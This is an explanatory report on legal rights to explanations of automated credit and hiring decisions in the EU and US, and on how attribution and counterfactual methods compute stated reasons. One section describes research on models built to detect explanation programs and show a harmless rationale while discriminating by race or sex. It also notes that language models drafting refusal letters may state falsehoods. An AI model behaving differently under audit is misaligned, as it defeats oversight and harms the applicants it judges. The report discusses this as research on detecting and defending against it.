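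The wording of Article 86 of the AI Act suggests that the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure. *Déjà vu?*, an article comparing Article 86 with the GDPR, contrasts this with the GDPR's focus on the logic involved. An operator could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by saying that a low score counted heavily against the customer, without saying why the score was low.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

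The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the requirements developers must meet before selling one, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028.

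It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It sits in the Act's chapter on enforcement, apart from the postponed duties, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and anyone who relies on it before December 2027 is likely to hear the company object that no system has that legal status until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

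The July regulation does not amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to that law separately, as part of its wider package of November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI amendments came from the same package. The Commission's draft of Article 22 would clarify that a company may fully automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. If legislators adopt this, lenders will find it easier to justify automated refusals, but they will still have to explain them, because the duty in Article 15(1)(h) applies to both lawful and unlawful automated decisions.

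### Is "actually applied" a demand for faithfulness?

CK had received a tidy explanation of a calculation that apparently did not produce her refusal, and the Court required an explanation of the calculation that did. A lender that used Model B but gave high debt as its reason for a refusal would therefore be in breach.

The Court did not say how to establish that an explanation is faithful, though. The Vienna judges had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine whether the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court answered that question together with two others, without mentioning checks by the applicant. A judge or regulator who receives the formula under the trade-secret procedure could check the explanation against it, but the Court describes their task as balancing rights and leaves it to them whether to do so.

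The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, including transparency, so the burden of proof should fall mainly on them. For a scorecard, the expert's list would be good evidence. A judge could put CK's data into the formula, check whether it produces the score the operator received, and repeat the test with other people's data.

Reproducing the score would prove much less for a neural network. If the company reruns its model on CK's data and gets the same score, it has shown that it kept the right model and data, but not that its explanation of the score is true.

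A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. If the company says that a different address would have led to approval, an expert can change the address and run the model again. The expert could also try every postcode in Austria while holding everything else about CK constant, since the number of runs is manageable. Proving that the postcode played no part would be harder, because nobody can test every combination of inputs. These tests require the version of the model that made the decision, so the company must have kept it even if it has since retrained the model.

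Other kinds of explanation are harder to judge. For example, an attribution method might report that income contributed 40% to a refusal, but no single experiment shows whether that figure is right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes many tests of faithfulness, with requirements so different that the same explanation can pass one and fail another. According to the paper, earlier research documents these disagreements but offers no basis for choosing one test over another for a given use. A company could therefore pick a test that its explanation passes. The Court's reasoning suggests one way for a judge to choose. Because the explanation exists to let someone contest the decision, a test would be wrong if it let an explanation pass despite omitting a decisive factor the applicant could have challenged.

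### Can technical methods meet the legal standard?

In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) draws on the SCHUFA ruling and national case law to argue that explainable AI, the family of methods for making models understandable to people, is essential for meeting Article 22's transparency obligations. Bauer and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about counterfactual explanations. They think the Court had in mind this kind of explanation of the individual case.

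The available explanation methods may not be accurate enough. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for these methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability. They found that each area requires different properties and that current methods fully satisfy none of them. The worst shortcomings were in faithfulness, which they call correctness, and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) similarly assesses methods against the AI Act and ranks them by their potential for compliance. This ranking can help a company choose a method, but a court would still need evidence about the particular explanation given.

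Górski objects to relying on technical explanations even when they are accurate. When he and others showed lawyers the output of common explanation methods, such as text with the influential passages highlighted, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it. He compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in a trial. A judge may follow the expert but cannot justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's opinion, and a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score. The bank should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them.

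EU guidelines on automated decisions already partly address this. Górski quotes a list from them that includes why the company considers each category of data relevant. A lender using Model B would have to tell applicant 5 why their neighbours' defaults are relevant to their loan, and might struggle to do so.

But a bank could write the justification Górski wants without knowing what its model computed. He suggests that language models could draft these texts from the case file and the output of technical methods. He acknowledges that they may state falsehoods, and wants a layer of logical rules to support them. If Model B had made the decision, a well-argued letter about applicant 5's debt would be worse than a clumsy one, because the applicant would be more likely to believe it. Górski's proposal therefore needs the ruling's requirement that the company explain what it "actually applied".

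*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are fundamentally mismatched. That may prove true of some large models, but it is too broad a claim about credit scoring. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, and specialists can interpret those directly. CK lacked an explanation because the company would not say how it had reached its result, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it was unable to.

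Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies that would produce reports explaining the scores. This could spare applicants a dispute like CK's, which was still going on when the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years after she won in 2019. The intermediary would need to be able to run the scoring company's model, or it would only pass on the company's own account.

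## What can a rejected job applicant find out?

An employer in the United States can usually reject someone without saying why. No federal law gives job applicants a general right to reasons like the one refused borrowers have under ECOA, or the one in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers hiring. Federal law does forbid employers from discriminating based on race, sex, age, disability and several other traits.

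An employer's reason for rejecting an applicant usually emerges only after someone complains or sues. Under a method the Supreme Court set out in 1973, the applicant first presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as being qualified and rejected while the employer kept looking. The employer must then state a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to prove that it is a pretext. This is workable when a manager made the decision and lawyers can question that manager under oath. It helps much less when someone applied online, received a form email and does not know whether a person or a program rejected them.

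Efforts to hold employers accountable for hiring software have mostly relied on group statistics and lawsuits instead. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has expressly allowed disparate-impact claims since 1991, so the CFPB's argument about the wording of ECOA does not apply to hiring.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, was one of the first laws to require an independent audit of software for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to evaluate people in the city. These employers and agencies must commission an audit every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool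 (N'dure, *NYC Local Law 144*). The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor does not have to look inside the tool. The city's rules require rates and ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The published summary gives the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data.

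Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a tool advances 300 of the men (30%) and 240 of the women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, so this tool just passes. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence.

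One of the 760 rejected women could learn very little from this figure. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 60 more of them would have got through, but the ratio does not show whether she would have been one of them or why the rates differ. The tool might mark people down for career breaks, which could act as a proxy for sex, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience.

She may not even know the ratio for the employer that rejected her. The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the published 0.80 could come from figures like these:

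| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 0.40 |
| Employer Y | 150 of 500 (30%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.80 |

Both employers could post the pooled result. A woman rejected by Employer X would then see a borderline figure, even though the tool advanced men there at two and a half times the rate of women. The median rule for scores can also hide a gap. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while very few women get an interview.

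Candidates can also ask what type of data the tool collects about them and where that data comes from. They can request an alternative assessment, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

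In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

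These breaches are possible, not proven, but a gap that wide suggests the department was not looking very hard. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Looking harder would only partly solve this problem, because applicants in these cases are often unaware that a tool screened them and so see no reason to complain.

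The audit made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of them.

### Colorado's new disclosure law

Colorado is about to give rejected applicants individual rights. Its original AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 after xAI sued, according to KPA's *Colorado workplace compliance news resources*. In May the governor signed a narrower replacement focused on disclosure (Byte Back, 2026).

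Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other fields. It covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must give notice that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the role the software played.

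The deployer must also tell the person how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct factual errors in the data but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

An employer can describe the software's role in a decision without explaining the software's output. It might write, "Our software ranked you 180th of 200 applicants, and we interviewed the top ten." The applicant would learn that the ranking was decisive, which is more than most rejected applicants know today, but not why they came 180th. The Act requires the human reviewer to have access to the "principal factors" behind the output, but it does not expressly require anyone to pass those factors on to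 the applicant.

The attorney general's first draft of the detailed rules, published in August, went further and would have required employers to be able to explain how the AI influenced the decision and how the tool used the person's data, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*. The draft would also have let people obtain their own ranks, scores and inferences in a form they could understand, not as unexplained internal codes, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The attorney general issued a revised draft in October and adopted the rules on 19 November.

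The adopted rules limit the defence that a person made the final decision. If software ranks or scores a candidate and someone at the employer sees the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an employer can rebut this presumption only with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. An employer could probably do this if the hiring manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples, but could not if the manager hired the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else.

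In New York, an employer that decides its tool is out of scope can say nothing, leaving the city to find out. Colorado will instead presume that scores shown to a recruiter made a difference unless the employer can prove otherwise. But that presumption concerns only the score's effect on the recruiter. An employer could document the recruiter's review in full without knowing why the software gave an applicant a low score.

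Staney reports that the rules give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. The reviewer may not use AI to help.

### What Colorado adds for borrowers

The Act applies to loans as well as jobs. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also cover decisions about existing accounts. A lender that already sends a federal adverse action notice does not have to send a second one if the first also contains what Colorado requires.

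Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, summarises the law as requiring banks to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan. The Act does this in two steps, by requiring the bank to disclose the types and sources of data on request and to tell the customer how to ask for the data itself and correct it.

Model B refused applicant 5 because of their postcode, and the federal notice would still give that reason. Under Colorado's law, the applicant would also learn the name of the model and its developer, and the source of the postcode data. If the lender had the wrong address, the applicant could have it corrected. If the address was right, they could ask a person to reconsider but could not demand a different score.

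### What developers owe the companies that use their tools

Because an employer can pass on only what it knows, the Act requires developers to give deployers a statement of the software's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also supply the information a deployer reasonably needs to make its own disclosures, and warn it about significant updates. A developer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer that it is withholding information.

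This package contains no weights or source code, and the Act does not expressly require test results. According to Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general asked the public whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, including the methods and results. Without test results, an employer may know that a tool has "known limitations" but be unable to judge how much they matter for its own applicants.

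Developers must keep records for three years, including version identifiers and logs of changes. An investigator could use these records to identify which version scored a particular applicant. However, the requirement does not guarantee that anyone kept a working copy of that version to rerun the application.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A company has 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which fits that budget. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise was undefined and did not bind the department (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making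 Technology Act*). It wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of any duties.

Businesses may get more time anyway. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in xAI's case had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

The Act could have more effect through discrimination suits under existing state law. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination onto the other. A developer therefore has reason to find out whether its tool discriminates when employers use it as intended. Plaintiffs can also bring the developer into the case and seek its internal documents.

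### California's two sets of rules

Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. As Seyfarth notes, they clarify existing law more than they create new duties. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which could matter a good deal to an applicant who sues.

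Separate rules under the state's privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. They give people access to more information than Colorado's Act does, including how the system processed their information to generate its output, the output itself and how the business used it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, mentions the system's "parameters" as part of this. Parameters are closer to the mechanism than anything in Colorado's Act, though a business could probably comply by describing the main ones rather than handing over a file of weights.

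The rules will probably help few rejected applicants. They apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a recruiter understands the score, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to overrule it. Even when the rules apply, an employer need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

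### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal challenge to hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on those grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

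On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says it made none of the decisions, because employers choose whom to reject. It also says the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The court has not yet ruled, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

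Workday's most telling argument is that, for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Three years into the case, the plaintiffs are still disputing whether software was involved, a more basic question than how it worked. A notice like Colorado's would have answered that question for many of them within 30 days of rejection.

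Workday also makes a weaker argument from the applicants' declarations, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. Finding out whether the features made a difference would require comparing rejection rates among all applicants, including those who got interviews.

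The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over does not include applicants' ages. Without them, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40, even with unlimited access to the model. According to Workday, the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, could in principle produce much more. Federal rules allow requests for any relevant material that is not privileged, if the burden is proportionate to the case. Judges can make a company reveal trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order. The plaintiffs could seek test results, design documents, each customer's settings and the models themselves.

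Bot Mutiny's account of the November filings does not indicate that the plaintiffs have inspected a model's weights or code, and they might not need to. An expert who could run the tool on real applications could change only the graduation year and test whether the tool penalises a strong hint of the applicant's age. Internal evidence could still help show that the features work in essentially the same way for every employer, which would answer part of Workday's objection to trying so many people's claims together.

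### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in a California state court. They argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, because it gathers information about applicants and sends employers a score of how well each one fits a job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would then apply, and the job seekers would not have to prove discrimination. Eightfold replied that it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

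The CFPB took a similar view of algorithmic hiring scores in 2024, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. A court can still read the statute the same way.

If a court did, employers would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting someone because of it, they would have to give that person a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute errors, and Eightfold would have to investigate. People who now receive only a form email would see the report in time to object to it.

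It would reveal less about the model. The Act gives people a right to see the information in their file, but exempts "risk scores or predictors". An applicant might see a score because the employer had to hand over the report containing it, and still have no right to learn how Eightfold calculated it. The main claims also concern what data the company collects and what it sends to employers, so the plaintiffs could win without their experts examining the model.

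## How are the stated reasons computed, and are they true of the model?

Gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and neural networks have no scorecard points to supply the reasons for a refusal. A lender that uses either must compute the reasons with a second program, which typically runs the model on altered versions of the application and records how the output changes. This is a behavioural explanation, but an applicant who reads "high debt" in a letter will probably take it as an account of what happened inside the model.

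### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many of these programs calculate Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. In lending, the method divides the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline among the inputs. Each input's share is called its attribution.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from debt and postcode, with these results for one applicant:

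| What the model knows | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 |
| Both inputs | 0.70 |

Together the two inputs raise the prediction by 0.40. To divide this increase between them, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect. Debt raises the prediction by 0.20 if it is added first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and by 0.30 if it is added second (from 0.40 to 0.70), so its share is 0.25. Postcode raises it by 0.10 if added first and by 0.20 if added second, so its share is 0.15. The shares always add up to the full change in the prediction.

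For a model with n inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is how much the prediction changes when j is added. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half. With 20 inputs, there are about a million sets to evaluate, so programs such as SHAP often estimate the shares from a sample.

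The hard part is calculating v(S). A model built for two inputs cannot run on one, so someone has to choose what to enter for postcode when S contains only debt. Developers usually enter other people's postcodes and average the predictions, so the attribution depends on which people they use.

### Choosing the comparison group

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing each refused applicant with an approved one. Their example used a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a profile close to the pass mark instead, because a notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short.

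Many different people score close to the pass mark, though. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 people drawn from everyone who had only just passed, then with the 50 just-passing people whom the model's decision trees sorted most like the applicant. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals.

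The table shows the applicant with the largest change, who had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their card limit. The contributions are in log-odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

| | People who just passed | People who just passed and had similar records |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a missed payment | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of card limit | 53% | 27% |
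| Contribution of missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |

The first group used as much of their card limits as the applicant did, so card borrowing could not explain why they passed and the applicant failed. Everyone in the second group had missed a payment, so missed payments explained less. Both columns are correct for the same model and the same person. But the applicant might respond to them very differently, because someone can pay down a card balance but can only wait for a missed payment to age.

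Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the simulation, so they knew the true risk formula. When they replaced the model with that formula, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of refusals. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Correlated inputs cause a worse problem, because they can lead a program to attribute a decision to an input the model does not use. Model B, which uses only postcode, refuses four of the first eight applicants, so the starting level is 0.50. It refuses applicant 5, which counts as 1.00, leaving a difference of 0.50 to divide among the inputs.

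One way to calculate debt's share is to combine applicant 5's debt with the postcodes of all eight people. Model B still refuses half of these combinations, so debt's share is 0 and postcode's is the full 0.50. The alternative is to use only the postcodes of people with similar debt. Model B refuses all four people with debt above 43%, so learning applicant 5's debt raises the expected refusal rate from 0.50 to 1.00. Learning the postcode does the same. Whichever input is considered first gets the full 0.50, and averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25. This method makes "high debt" a joint leading reason for the refusal, even though Model B did not use debt to make the decision.

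The second calculation is useful for measuring how much can be learned about someone's chance of refusal from their debt, but American lenders' notices must name factors they actually scored. The first calculation is better for that purpose, though it can create impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the share of a card limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of these three figures makes the record inconsistent. They treat the three as a single block, which keeps the records possible, but the result cannot show which of the three figures mattered.

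### Factors that matter only in combination

Shapley values can also keep an important factor off the notice. *Navigating Disagreement* gives the example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, so history and card use receive 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries.

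Correcting the card use alone would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either problem the notice listed. If the card figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the notice gave them no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't solve this, because it fails in the opposite case. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem appears to matter.

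### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person the smallest change that would have produced a different decision, without dividing responsibility for the decision among the inputs. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies give people such explanations. A lender can compute one without looking inside the model, by searching for the hypothetical applicant who most resembles the real one and whom the model would approve.

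The search needs a measure of similarity. The earlier model, Model C, refuses people only if both their debt and their postcode's default rate are over the limit. It would have approved applicant 5 if their debt had been 43% instead of 45%, or if the postcode rate had been 8% instead of 9%. The postcode change is smaller in percentage points. But among the first eight applicants, debt has a range of 38 points and the postcode rate a range of 11, so the debt change is smaller as a share of its range (about 5%, against about 9%). The lender could truthfully describe either as the smallest change, depending on the measure.

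Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this freedom matters most when the two sides are in dispute. Someone who wants to be approved next time needs to hear about things they can change, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to hear about race, sex or age, so one explanation will rarely serve both. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one, which other philosophers have called "explanation hacking".

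Disclosing every change to a candidate's traits that would alter the decision is difficult. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a candidate if only her race or only her sex were different, but would interview a white man with the same record. Checking the traits one by one would miss this. With five such traits and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

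They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. A borrower refused by Model B could enter a different postcode and see the decision flip. This would help less if the company had removed race from the inputs and the model relied on a proxy, because the borrower would have to guess what the proxy was.

### Models built to deceive the explanation program

A dishonest company could go further and design its model to produce false explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how. LIME, like SHAP, computes attributions from invented cases. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Many of these copies look unlike real people, so the researchers trained a detector to identify them. They then built a model that decided by race or sex alone when the detector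 classified a case as real, and by something harmless when it classified the case as invented.

The researchers tried this on records of criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers. For the borrowers, the biased part used only sex to decide, but LIME ranked the loan's rate as a share of income as the top factor in 91% of test cases, and SHAP did so in 85%. For the defendants, the biased part used only race, but a meaningless invented input ranked first in 100% of cases under LIME and 84% under SHAP.

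The attack has practical limits. The versions built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real people as invented ones, so they matched the original biased decisions for only 80% of the borrowers and 91% of the defendants. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the company would need to know or guess which program an investigator would use. The model also still discriminated against real people, which an investigator could discover by comparing outcomes between sexes or races. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

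A lender that wants to mislead can more easily do so by choosing among defensible explanations. *Navigating Disagreement* summarises a 2022 argument by Bordt and colleagues that explanations computed after the fact are unsuited to disputes, because their ambiguity lets companies select ones that are hard to contest. For example, someone could defend either of Sudjianto and Burakov's two comparison groups in good faith, so a lender could choose whichever suited it, and an investigator who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

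### When explanation methods disagree

Honest lenders also have to choose an explanation method. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and that practitioners mostly resolved these disagreements by rules of thumb. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on synthetic data and two public datasets and found that none was best under all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can yield explanations that sound plausible but are wrong.

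Reasons can also change when the method stays the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) applied SHAP to several models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks from model to model, but the ranks of those in the middle varied much more. This suggests that the first reason on a notice is more likely to be stable than the third or fourth, and that a lender could retrain its model and give different reasons to an applicant whose data hadn't changed. The variation does not prove that SHAP was wrong, because different models may really use the inputs differently.

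A lender could try to settle such disagreements by checking each explanation against the model with two common tests. The comprehensiveness test removes the factors the explanation names and checks whether the decision changes. The sufficiency test keeps only those factors and checks whether the decision stays the same.

Suppose a lender tells applicant 5 that it refused them because of high debt. "Removing" a factor here means replacing its value with that of a typical approved applicant. Unlike Model C, a new Model D refuses people if either their debt or their postcode is bad.

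| | Remove the high debt | Keep only the high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Model C (both needed) | Approves, so the reason passes | Approves, so the reason fails |
| Model D (either is enough) | Refuses, so the reason fails | Refuses, so the reason passes |

Each model fails one of the two tests, and each failure shows that the lender has left out the postcode, so an investigator should run both tests.

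*Navigating Disagreement* proves that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with a third test, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the model's score. The paper recommends publishing the choice of test and the reasons for it, which a regulator could then at least question.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

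Even a faithful explanation may not help an applicant overturn a refusal. People often compare the explanation with common sense, hoping to spot a mistake. An applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved their chances, which seems backwards. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that even if common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, not necessarily in the case itself.

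Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If the model would approve someone almost identical to a refused applicant, it may have misjudged one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. LIME's simple formula summarises the model's behaviour around an applicant, so a strange result may come from one of the altered copies. According to the paper, one version of Shapley values is even weaker because it relies on predictions for people very different from the applicant.

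Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 models that were equally accurate and equally well founded, and 70 of them would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that was wrong about this person. The disagreement is a good reason to review the case, but it does not show which answer is right.

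The other two are more familiar. An applicant can show that the lender had incorrect facts and that the model would have approved the application with the correct ones. To do this, the applicant needs to see the data and have a way to rerun the model. Or the applicant can produce relevant information that the model didn't use. The paper's example is a student accused of cheating who has earlier drafts of the essay. A borrower might have a signed contract for a better-paid job.

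This argument is deliberately limited to whether a lender misjudged someone by its own standards. A faithful explanation can be most useful for judging whether those standards are acceptable. Huang and Grote argue that if changing only an applicant's race would have changed the decision, the applicant has grounds to demand a review, whatever the lender says its main reason was. Nobody needs to show that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

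### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. In Slack and colleagues' summary, she objects that explanations computed after the fact may not be faithful and present correlations rather than information about the original computation. A short scorecard or a small decision tree needs no second program to explain it, because anyone with a copy can follow the calculation for a given applicant.

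This would expose Model B immediately, and nobody would have to argue about whether the points described the model. A lender with a scorecard still picks a comparison group, but an investigator could see all the points, work out the alternatives and ask why the lender preferred one.

The main objection to simpler models is that they predict less accurately. An early draft of *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) reported that moving from a logistic regression with 20 variables to a neural network with 50 raised the AUC by 5%, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.84, for example. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults. Some of the gain may have come from the 30 extra variables, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much accuracy is lost by using a more readable model.

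FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, compared logistic regression with machine learning using anonymised data from a national credit bureau and a company that collects bank account data. Its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) reports that a machine-learning model using both sources was the most accurate and generally approved the most people. A machine-learning model using bureau data alone often came second. A ban on complex models would therefore hurt some borrowers who would have repaid a loan but whom a simpler model would rate as too risky.

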